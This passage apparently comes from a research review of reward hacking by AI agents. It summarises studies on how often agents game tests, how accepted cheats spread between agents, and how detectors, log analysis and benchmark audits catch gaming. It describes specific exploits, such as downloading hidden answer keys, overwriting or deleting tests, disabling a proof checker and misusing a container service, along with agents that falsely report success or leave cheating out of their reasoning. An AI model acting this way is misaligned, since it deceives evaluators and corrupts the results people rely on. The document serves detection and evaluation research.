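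Roth and colleagues found a similar pattern in earlier tests with text games. Gaming became more common in most models and games as the researchers allowed fewer guesses in Wordle or added disks to the Tower of Hanoi. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, agents gamed more often when the original version of the task was easier, perhaps because the altered tasks had no honest solution and cheats were simpler to write for easy tasks.

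The evidence on task length is weaker. Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, each using the results of the one before. Gaming was rare in chains of one or two steps, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five steps, and then levelled off. Some increase is inevitable because a longer chain offers more chances to cheat. An agent with a 1% chance of cheating at each step would cheat in about 5% of five-step chains. But that would produce a steady rise, without the jump or the plateau. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step being the first one graded on hidden data, which prevents the agent from checking its own work. If so, the type of check affects gaming more than the length of the task does.

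### Pressure from prompts and from training

Threatening agents seems to have little effect on how often they game their metrics. In the text games, Roth and colleagues told some agents only to win, promised others rewards and punishments, and told a third group that their existence depended on winning. The gaming rate hardly changed, though the Claude and Gemini models gamed less under more stress.

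Training has a larger effect. Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening whatever behavior earns a high score, including gaming if the score allows it. Thaman compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from the same base model but relied on reinforcement learning for its later training. V3 gamed 0.6% of its runs and R1-Zero 13.9%, with a similar gap in all four kinds of task. Other parts of their training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

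In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on hard programming problems with a grader that three known tricks could fool. Some models read about the tricks in their prompt, and others had learned about the testing software from documents earlier in training. Gaming emerged in all four models in both settings. When the prompt forbade gaming, it still appeared, but later and less often. These experiments show that training with a weak grader can lead models that already know how to exploit it to do so, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

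### Seeing another agent's shortcut accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on whether gaming spreads between agents. Each programming problem had one faulty test, which an agent could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. When working alone, 7% of agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule. The rate was 94% when a record of the team's work showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% when the record contained only honest work.

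A single sentence telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted greatly increased cheating. Of the agents given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen any cheat, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence. Many teams would consider the sentence a harmless description of how their system works.

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but didn't stop it. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because an accepted cheat looks like permission and any working cheat shows the agent how to do it. A "rejected" label removes the permission but leaves the method visible, so a team would do better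 to remove the code from the shared record.

Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before a cheat had been accepted. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning about the faulty test reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. When the record already showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

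Cheating can also carry over from one problem to the next. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not. The 70% fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so starting a new session may be a simple precaution. Roth and colleagues also found carry-over in repeated games of Wordle, where an agent that had gamed one game almost always gamed later ones. But in Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbors on the first problem and did not carry over to the second, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

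Vaid and Hu found different models vulnerable to examples of cheating. In Vaid's experiments, every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Hu and colleagues showed agents code from a model that had learned to game its grader. Claude Opus 4.7 copied the trick in 52–85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 copied it in less than 1%.

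The studies used different models and different cheats. Opus 4.7 often copied a trick in a configuration file that looked like ordinary testing code, but its copying rate was only 15–19% when the examples used a bare command to end the test program early. An agent may copy a disguised trick partly because it looks like good practice, so neither study is a sound basis for ranking developers.

### Do newer models game less, or do testers catch less?

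The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic do well on several tests for gaming. They were the seven models that gamed least on Gray Swan's tracker. Compagna (2026), writing for the security company Endor Labs, ran GPT-6 Astra on a set of real coding tasks. An initial check flagged 16 cases as suspicious, but a review cleared them all, leaving no confirmed cheating.

Gaming doesn't seem to decline steadily with newer models. According to the news site Forkast, METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of the GPT-6 models, than in any public model it had evaluated before. In its July study, AISI found no clear trend with capability, and it suggests that training methods matter more. Release dates don't predict the rate well either. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon six days apart in November 2026, and Gray Swan measured rates of 18.6% and 8.0%, respectively.

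Testers may also be missing more cheating. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. In the July study, models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for actions AISI classed as cheating. A judge that depends on the reasoning would tend to miss such cases.

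An agent that suspects a test may also behave better than it would on real tasks. Ghosh's experiment gives this some support, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 gamed far fewer tasks when the prompt mentioned an AI reviewer. But recognizing a test doesn't always produce good behavior. Forkast describes an assessment by Apollo Research, a safety lab, in which a model tried to work out what the test was measuring and was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples. GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate in METR's tests also shows that a model can cheat often while being evaluated.

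The most useful evidence comes from tests that don't depend on what an agent writes about itself. Vaid judged agents by the code they submitted, so Claude Opus 5.5 could not have hidden a cheat by leaving it out of its reasoning. Its clean record is good evidence of restraint, although it might have behaved differently if it believed nobody was testing it. Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench records file access directly. In runs without a warning, it caught Claude Opus 5 cheating 31% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 35%. Running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tasks would show whether their rates stay as low as they are elsewhere when an answer is easy to find, provided they don't recognize the `admin` folder as a trap.

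## What evidence separates a gamed success from a real one?

A reviewer who sees only a correct result can't tell whether the agent did the work or copied the answer. Evidence that could help ranges from the finished work to records kept by the system hosting the agent.

### The case for reading logs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that pass rates alone can't support claims about what an agent can do or whether it is safe to use. An agent that copied a fix may lack the skill its score implies, and one that reached the right answer may have done something dangerous on the way. Checking for either problem requires the log, which records everything the agent received, each action and its result, and the final submission with the grader's decision.

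Their case study is the airline part of tau-bench. They examined runs by 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a score that estimates an agent's chance of completing the same task five times in a row. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did relatively worse. They had two model judges review failed runs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, then checked every task by hand.

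Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents had scored only about 1.6% on them. But this search could hardly have lowered the score, because the judges considered only runs that the benchmark had marked as failures. Cao and colleagues reviewed the passes on tau-bench and found many that broke the company's rules.

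In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushed the agent to break the airline's policy. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though their overall scores were similar.

Kirgis and colleagues address the objection that a well-built benchmark wouldn't need log analysis. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut, and BenchJack supports this because it broke benchmarks again after they had been repaired. Another objection they address is that a success counts however the agent achieved it. That is reasonable for someone who only wants one bug fixed, but a benchmark is supposed to predict how the agent will do on other work.

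The third objection is that reading logs at scale requires model judges, which are expensive and bring back the errors that log analysis was meant to find. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behavior in a finished log is easier than doing the task, and cheaper than running many more tests. Their results only partly support this. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones. People also disagreed on 9 of the 50 tasks, where a separate manual review by Amazon reached a different conclusion.

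### Finished code, held-out tests and changed files

Reviewers can get some evidence without reading the whole log. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues compared three ways to do this: running held-out tests, detecting changes to the test files, and asking a model judge to read the final code. They gave 154 hard programming puzzles to OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, using models from 2025. The agents could read and edit most of the tests, but up to 30% were held out. A person reviewed every solution that at least one method had flagged.

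Fourteen solutions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven involved gaming, three used a partial method that worked only on some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests also missed some bad work, since three of Claude's partial methods passed every test.

Detecting changed files was less useful here. Only Gemini changed or deleted the test files. In at least five runs it deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently because it had learned to clean up after itself. In another run it removed the script's time limit, although its solution would have passed the original version. Gemini probably should have left these files alone, but its solution was correct in all of these runs.

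The model judges, which saw only the problem and the final code, did best. Human review confirmed 12 cases of gaming across 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code. GPT-5, one of the judges, missed two of them and wrongly flagged three other runs, or about 1%. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test.

The published percentages imply only four cases of gaming, excluding the nine problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers. GPT-5 caught all four, but a judge that missed a third of such cases would also catch all four about one time in five. The reviewers checked only some of the solutions that no method had flagged, so GPT-5 may have missed other cases.

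Claude sometimes hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests, so a search limited to passing runs would miss some attempts to game the tests. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels attempts separately from successes. If an agent deletes one failing test but another still fails, the run is an unsuccessful attempt. A detector trained only on successful gaming would treat the deletion as harmless. In 150 of the paper's runs, the agent added special cases for the visible inputs, yet the program still passed the hidden tests.

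A suspicious score is weak evidence of gaming without a record of how the agent got it. Atinafu and Cohen checked whether the evaluation program had changed, logged which files the training program read, and compared the agent's reported score with one from a trusted copy of the grader. The two scores differed in 11 of 240 control runs without protections, even though the agent had changed nothing. Atinafu and Cohen labeled these runs inconclusive, which kept their false-alarm rate at zero.

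### Reading the transcript

The final code can't show that an agent looked up the answer, so a judge may need the transcript. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested whether models could find gaming in longer coding sessions. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write realistic transcripts with subtle shortcuts, along with honest ones that were hard to recognize as honest. After software engineers reviewed them, 268 gamed and 249 honest transcripts remained.

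GPT-5.2 did best, scoring 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. These scores average the F1 scores for gamed and honest transcripts, so they don't show the share of gaming it caught. Random guessing would score about 50% on an even mix. Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an honest run as gamed when it read transcripts one at a time, but it missed most of the gamed ones. Its score rose by 34 points when it read ten at a time, perhaps because shortcuts are easier to spot next to honest work.

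The judges were much better at identifying test manipulation than leaked information or misused tools. They also tended to excuse a shortcut if the user in the transcript had accepted it, or if the agent had described it openly. A user may accept a shortcut without understanding it, so the user's approval is poor evidence that the work is sound.

Judges can also misread a plain list of actions. Advani tested them on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in email, shopping and other personal apps, where some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. The judges saw which calls each agent had made to the apps and had to distinguish false claims of success from admitted failures. The best AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance. Judges tended to treat a longer list of calls as a sign of success, even if the agent had only read data. A simple classifier trained on such lists scored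 0.95 on new tasks, so the lists contained enough information to tell the two apart.

### How much the written reasoning adds

Studies disagree on how much an agent's written reasoning, when the transcript includes it, helps reviewers detect gaming. METR tested model judges on MALT, a collection of labeled transcripts that includes 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking. The best judges caught 80–90% of bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. Seeing the agent's reasoning made little difference in detecting reward hacking, probably because the shortcut appears in the agent's code or commands. It helped more with sandbagging, where an agent deliberately does badly, because deliberate mistakes can look like honest ones.

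Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, found a much larger effect. They prompted three models to look for ways around the graders of command-line tasks and collected 3,632 gamed runs. GPT-5.4 then tried to tell these runs from 2,352 honest ones. With the cutoff set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the honest runs, it caught 82% of the gamed runs when it saw the full transcript. This fell to 62% when the reasoning no longer mentioned hacking, and to 44% when only the actions and their results remained.

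If 50 of 1,000 runs involved gaming, the judge would catch 41 of them with the full transcript and raise about 48 false alarms. With only the actions, it would catch 22, with the same number of false alarms.

The prompt may explain part of the difference from METR's result, because an agent asked to find a way around the grader is likely to discuss doing so in its reasoning. The honest runs received the same scores in all three comparisons, so commentary was evidently removed only from the gamed runs. The fall to 44% may therefore partly reflect the change in format. Some agents also write little reasoning, and training can teach them not to mention shortcuts in it.

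Someone who runs the model can also look at its internal states, the numbers it computes while writing, but most customers of closed models can't. Jiang and colleagues combined internal states with simple features of the final files to detect shortcuts by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Their detector averaged an AUROC of 0.997 within each programming problem. But their prompts encouraged shortcuts, and most of the labels came from a GPT-5.4 judge that had read the final files. The figure mainly shows how well the detector predicts the judge's labels, although a human audit confirmed 97% of a sample of labels.

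### Telling gaming from honest failure

In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task in which gaming and honest mistakes both often leave the score above the agent's real progress. The agent must match customer orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can raise the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without checking them. The host system logs every action.

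Kezendirane tests whether gaming raised a score by replaying the log, undoing the suspicious step's effect on the final result and recalculating the score. For example, three agents are each given six orders, get three right and score 100%. The first made honest mistakes on the other three, so there is nothing to undo and its score stays at 100%. The second marked three orders complete without doing the work, and the third removed three from its list. Undoing either step lowers that agent's score to 50%.

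Kezendirane then tested detectors on 60 runs by a small Llama model, including 14 attempts at gaming and 35 honest failures. A program with two fixed rules caught all 14 attempts and wrongly flagged one honest failure. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given the log and a summary of what each action changed, caught nine attempts and wrongly flagged one honest failure. With one prompt, a Llama judge caught four attempts and raised no false alarms. With another prompt, it caught 13 but raised 20 false alarms.

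In 25 scripted runs, the agent used a new trick to raise the share of orders marked complete, adding extra orders to its list and completing them. The rules did not cover this. Gemini usually described the extra orders correctly but never flagged them, even when its prompt defined manipulation as any action that raised the score without real progress. The Llama judge flagged all 25 runs under one prompt, but its explanations incorrectly described the agent as removing orders. A reviewer who checked such an explanation against the log might well have dismissed a correct flag.

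### How BenchShield traces a score to its source

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to whole benchmarks, following the path from the task's source files to the final score. The system sets up the task, the agent works on it and submits certain files, the grader evaluates them, and the system collects the score and releases any logs or feedback. Gaming can occur at several points along this path.

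| What should hold | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Protected information stays hidden | The agent downloads the answer key |
| The agent can't control the grader | The agent changes a setting that the grader relies on |
| Only approved files reach the grader | An undeclared file affects the result |
| The score comes from the grader | The system reads a score that the agent wrote |
| Errors don't count as success | The system accepts a run after the grader crashes |
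| Information doesn't leak between runs | Files from an earlier run reveal an answer |
| Accepted work meets the task's purpose | The submission satisfies the tests without doing the job |

Before a run, BenchShield maps which files the agent may see, which belong to the grader, and what the agent should submit. It then looks for exposure, meaning any route by which protected information could reach the agent or the agent could influence its score.

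During the run, BenchShield looks for signs that the agent used an exploit by combining the agent's tool calls with the host's records of what reached the grader and where the score came from. Fixed rules check the first six conditions in the table. When a question depends on meaning, separate model auditors read selected evidence. They can add a flag but can't alter the underlying records.

BenchShield reports one of four verdicts alongside the ordinary pass or fail.

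| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Checked | The run satisfies the checks, and the required evidence is present |
| VectorExposed | The task offers a way to game it, but there is no evidence that this run used it |
| AgentViolation | The evidence shows that the agent tried or used a forbidden route |
| Inconclusive | Evidence is missing or contradictory, or BenchShield doesn't support the setup |

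In one Terminal-Bench 3 task, an agent has to work out which billing records belong to the same customer. One agent built a method from the records. Another found the benchmark's public code, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them to the required format. Both got full marks. The task was open to this exploit in both runs, but only the second run was a violation.

An agent can also receive AgentViolation without gaining anything. In another task, an agent could not write to the folder that held the graded output, so it used an unprotected service that controlled the agent's container to place the file there. The grader rejected the file, and the agent scored zero. No file in the task mentioned the service, so even a perfect inspection of the task before the run would not have revealed this route.

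### What the 96% and 36% figures measure

Zheng and colleagues tested the verdicts on 144 staged runs from 60 tasks. Some runs used the benchmark's own solution, others used a live agent guided towards an honest solution, and the gamed runs replayed known exploits.

| Type of run | Checked | VectorExposed | AgentViolation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, safe task | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
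| Honest, exposed task | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Gamed | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield gave a definite verdict on 126 runs and was right on 121, or 96%. Counting the 18 inconclusive verdicts as failures lowers this to 84%. No gamed run received a verdict of "Checked", which matters most to someone using the verdict to approve results. But replaying known exploits is easier than finding new ones, so accuracy may be lower in ordinary use.

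Zheng and colleagues had a model judge whether runs were gamed using only the task, the transcript and the pass or fail result. On 40 runs from 26 tasks, its average accuracy over three trials was 36.4%. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the gamed runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the others. They conclude that a transcript doesn't contain enough information for reliable detection.

The 60-point gap between the judge's accuracy and BenchShield's doesn't measure how much system records add. A judge with no useful information could guess and be right about half the time, so missing records alone don't explain the judge's 36% accuracy. The judge and the human annotators may have disagreed about what counts as gaming, or the sample may have contained many misleading runs. The two accuracy figures also come from different sets of runs, and BenchShield chose among more verdicts than the judge's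 yes or no.

Zheng and colleagues also found gaming in 314 of the 456 runs they labeled (69%), but that figure doesn't measure how common gaming is. They chose those runs from more than 31,000, kept only tasks with complete records, and included runs in which someone had prompted the agent to cheat. For SkillsBench, one of their three sources, 48 of the 55 labeled runs (87%) involved gaming. Those 48 runs make up 0.2% of the full pool of 23,648, but the true rate for the pool could be anywhere above that because nobody labeled the rest.

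The labeled runs are more useful for showing when gaming happens. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. A reviewer who reads only the beginning of a transcript would usually see honest work.

### Why model judges did well in one study and badly in another

Model judges did well in EvilGenie and poorly in BenchShield, but both results can be right because the judges faced different problems. In EvilGenie, the file the judge read usually contained the evidence, such as a list of test inputs and their answers, which would look wrong to anyone who knows the task. The programs were also short, and most runs were plainly honest.

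In BenchShield's tasks, the transcript may not be enough to tell a gamed success from a real one. It can also matter whether a downloaded file was a protected answer key or whether an edited file reached the grader. One agent tried to alter a stored copy of the software used to check mathematical proofs, then gave up. It later gamed the task by submitting code that turned off part of the proof checker. The host's records show that only the submitted code affected the result.

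Gabor and colleagues themselves expect judges to do worse on larger programs with less clear goals. But judges with transcripts did fairly well on METR's tasks and those of Bercovich and colleagues, which also involve many steps. BenchShield's 36% is therefore no more typical than EvilGenie's near-perfect result.

| Source | Evidence | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor and colleagues | Problem and final code | 308, of which 12 gamed | GPT-5 caught 10, with 3 false alarms |
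| METR | Transcript with reasoning | 103 gamed, 1,014 honest | Best judges caught 80–90%, with 5% false alarms |
| Bercovich and colleagues | Full transcript | 3,632 gamed, 2,352 honest | 82% caught, with 5% false alarms |
| Bercovich and colleagues | Actions and results only | The same runs | 44% caught, with 5% false alarms |
| Kezendirane | Host's log, fixed rules | 14 attempts, 35 honest failures | 14 caught, with 1 false alarm |
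| Zheng and colleagues | Transcript and pass or fail result | 40 | 36% accuracy |
| Zheng and colleagues | System records and model auditors | 144 | 96% accuracy on the 126 definite verdicts |

### Whether an allowed action served the goal

Some gaming breaks no access rule. In another task from Zheng and colleagues, an agent had to write a program that marks answers to mathematics problems, run a particular language model on the problems and report its accuracy. The agent submitted a marking program that had memorized the visible tests and could read the expected verdict from the program that called it. It also made up the language model's answers from the answer key. The agent wrote only files it was allowed to write, so the fixed rules did not catch the gaming. A model auditor caught it by comparing the files with the task's stated purpose.

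Zheng and colleagues examined six kinds of isolation, including a separate environment for the grader, and none removed any of the gaming routes that depended on what the submission meant. An action such as opening a web page can also be legitimate in one task and gaming in another.

Some cases are harder because informed people could disagree about them. Some agents in EvilGenie tried every possibility for small inputs and returned a fixed guess, such as zero, for large ones. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned but not reward hacking, because it might be a sincere best effort. They also think it could be reasonable for an agent to correct a test that rejects valid answers. The log can show what the agent did, but not whether the person who set the task would have accepted it.

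BenchShield lets that person say so in advance. The setup file for the billing task includes the question of whether the agent inferred the customer groups from the records or copied them from published answers. With that question, an auditor knows what to look for and doesn't have to guess what the task was for.

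## How can an interface show that a metric is easy to game?

Some metrics have weaknesses that could affect any run, such as a grader that reads its result from a file the agent can write. An interface can show a warning about these weaknesses beside the score, where a reviewer sees it before opening a transcript. Two published checklists describe what the warning would need to cover.

### Two checklists for auditing a metric

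*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 43 items in three parts. Ten items concern task validity, meaning that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill the designers want to measure. Twenty concern outcome validity, meaning that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent completed the task. The other 13 concern reporting, such as whether the developers publish their code and estimate how much known flaws affect the scores.

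The customer-service benchmark tau-bench fails on task validity. Some of its customers make requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. Correctly refusing leaves the airline's database unchanged, but so does doing nothing. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38%, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

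Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and none met every reporting standard. One of them, SWE-Lancer, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent that didn't have the password could still overwrite them and score 100% without doing any of the work. Another, KernelBench, which grades programs for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shapes or memory layouts, so it overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

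Flaws in a benchmark can also lower a score. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary desktop software, and 13 of its 46 browser tasks broke when the websites they relied on changed. This made one agent's score on the browser tasks 28 points too low. A warning should therefore show whether a flaw makes the score too high or too low.

The newer Agent-Eval Checklist comes from Wang and colleagues, the developers of BenchJack. It concentrates on security, with 30 yes-or-no questions in seven groups.

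| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Does the grading code run outside the agent's container? |
| Input handling | 4 | Does the grader avoid running the agent's text as code? |
| Model judges | 5 | Do clear markers separate the agent's answer from the judge's instructions? |
| Scoring | 5 | Do crashed and failed tasks still count in the total? |
| Evaluation logic | 3 | Does an agent that returns nothing score zero on every task? |
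| Permissions | 5 | Does the agent have only the access that the task requires? |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | Has someone attacked the whole process, from setup to scoring? |

Asking the question about an agent that returns nothing would have revealed the flaw in tau-bench, and answering it takes almost no effort. Wang and colleagues argue for checks like this before any agent runs, because monitoring transcripts can find gaming only after it has happened and adds to the cost of every run. But answering all 30 questions by hand takes time, and someone has to do it again for each new version of a benchmark.

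Both checklists cover tests, matching rules and model judges, but not customer ratings, resolved tickets or an agent's own report that it has finished. Zhu and colleagues warn that their list may be incomplete because they built it from 17 benchmarks that leading developers used between January 2024 and March 2025.

### Turning the answers into a label

A reviewer won't read 30 checklist answers beside every score, so an interface has to summarize them. Zhu and colleagues gave a benchmark one point for each item it satisfied and averaged the points within each part. An average works badly as a warning, because a benchmark could satisfy 29 of the 30 Agent-Eval questions (97%) and still let the agent set its own score. One flaw shared by every task can do more damage than many small ones, so a label would be more useful if it named the most serious remaining way to game the metric and the share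 of tasks it affects.

The table below is a proposed label for SWE-bench Verified. Most of the information exists, but it is scattered across several publications.

| Field | Possible entry | Where the information is now |
|---|---|---|
| What the score counts | Share of bug-fix tasks in which every test passes | Epoch AI's benchmark page |
| Goal it stands for | Fixes that the project's maintainers would accept | Proposed wording |
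| What the agent can reach | The project's code, but not the internet or later commits | Epoch AI's page, for its own setup only |
| Known gaming routes | A configuration file in the patch can change test results, and a model may remember published fixes | Wang and colleagues, OpenAI |
| Last audit | February 2026: 138 difficult tasks, 59% with serious faults | OpenAI |
| Passes that survived a hand check | About half, for models up to 2025 | METR's study with maintainers |

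The last field matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a pass, but it takes the most work to fill in. It should give the sample size. If reviewers check 50 passes and confirm 45, the true share of valid passes could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. The field should also name the agent, because METR's maintainers found different kinds of fault in different models' work.

Some developers already publish their checklist answers. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents that try to improve scientific machine-learning models, goes through the three parts of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It reports that the agent can't reach the held-out test set, a separate agent calculates the score, and another agent inspects every run for gaming. It names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap. The developers audited their own benchmark, so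 a label should also show who did the audit.

An interface that shows when a benchmark was audited should also show which version was audited. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined the AutoLab benchmark and found 24 tasks that agents could game, 19 of them because of exposed hidden data or faults in grading. Several agents did honest work on these tasks anyway, so a run of clean transcripts doesn't show that a benchmark can't be gamed. The paper recommends a new audit whenever the task's container, the grader, the harness or the scoring rule changes. An interface could automatically mark an audit as out of date after any such change. Part of an old audit may still hold, however. For example, OpenAI's findings about badly written tests remain true if someone runs the same tests in a new harness.

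BenchShield's exposure verdict could fill in the field for gaming routes task by task. Other automated methods can point auditors to suspicious tasks. Stanford's *fantastic bugs* describes a method that looks for unusual patterns in how models answer each question, then has a language model review the results before an expert does. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions it picked out were flawed. The LessWrong post *every benchmark is broken* describes having Claude Opus 4.5 rate the test coverage of each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task from 1 to 5, even though people had already spent an average of three hours reviewing each task.

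Such ratings are easy to update, but the interface should label them as a model's estimates. OpenAI's two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro suggest that automated audits may be worst at finding the faults that let bad work pass.

### Showing a score with and without suspect runs

A label describes what could have gone wrong. Once reviewers have checked the runs, the interface can also show how much the score depends on the doubtful ones. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme example of this dependence.

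METR measures AI agents by their 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. Language models, keyword searches and people flag runs for possible gaming. Several human reviewers then check those runs and decide whether to change the scores.

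METR (2026) gives examples of how GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR published three estimates.

| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
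| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of the best existing models.

The way METR calculates a time horizon helps explain why the estimates are so far apart. As a simplified example, suppose an agent honestly completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks, and games another 30% of the 16-hour tasks. If the gamed runs count as failures, a logistic curve through the two success rates, plotted against the logarithm of task length, crosses 50% at 10 hours, which is the time horizon. Counting the gamed runs as successes raises the rate on 16-hour tasks to 70% and the horizon to about 420 hours. Excluding them gives a rate of 57% and a horizon of about 28 hours. Only the 10-hour estimate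 falls within the range of tasks the agent attempted. The other two come from extending the curve past 16 hours, where a small change in its slope can change the estimate greatly.

Since May 2026, METR's chart has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are above 16 hours, as is much of the third's confidence interval. A dashboard with room for one line could show "11 hours if cheating is scored as failure, over 270 if scored as success; unreliable above 16".

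The three calculations are simpler for an ordinary pass rate. If n runs include p passes, and s of those passes are suspect, the score is p/n if the suspect passes count as passes, (p − s)/n if they count as failures, and (p − s)/(n − s) if they are left out. Leaving them out assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard ones. For METR, leaving out the cheating attempts also removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

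In the Cybench experiment by Kouremetis and colleagues, GPT-5.4 originally scored 43%. Its score was 9% with passes by cheating counted as failures, and 13% with those runs left out. None of these three scores can replace a rerun. When the model was rerun under the milder rule against cheating, its clean passes came to 39%. An interface should show the adjusted scores to indicate how uncertain the original score is, and replace them with the result of a clean rerun when there is one. Even the lowest adjusted score may be too high, because reviewers may have missed some of the cheating.

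### What leaderboards and benchmark pages disclose

METR's time-horizon page already does several things that a label would do. It has a dated list of updates, including a March 2026 correction of a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. Readers can also see the individual tasks behind each estimate, which matters because a smooth curve can hide how little data lies near the important part. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, only 14 of METR's tasks were that long. METR has since added more tasks, but a label showing the number of tasks near the estimate would have made this weakness obvious.

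Epoch AI's page for SWE-bench Verified puts the word "Flawed" beside the benchmark's name but doesn't explain it there. The page gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors. OpenAI's audit put the share with serious faults at about 16%, even though it covered only difficult tasks. Readers can't tell from a single word or an old percentage which problem it refers to, or whether anyone has checked the benchmark again since.

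Epoch AI handles version changes more clearly. In February 2026 it upgraded the tools and limits it gives agents on this benchmark and retested key models, whose scores rose significantly. By default, its graph now shows only results from the new version. Otherwise, a reader could mistake better testing software for better models. Epoch AI also discloses on the page that it leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers, and that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points.

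An interface can show a notice before corrected scores are ready. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review of the mathematics benchmark had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of these findings seemed valid. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update a month later addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The early notice understated the extent of the errors, but it served readers better than leaving the scores unmarked for a month.

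Corrections like this can change which model looks best. Stanford (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-to-last to second on one benchmark after researchers fixed the faulty questions. A buyer who saw only a general warning that the scores were less reliable would not have known that the order was wrong. If a benchmark's known errors could change the ranking, its page should show a warning about this next to the ranking.

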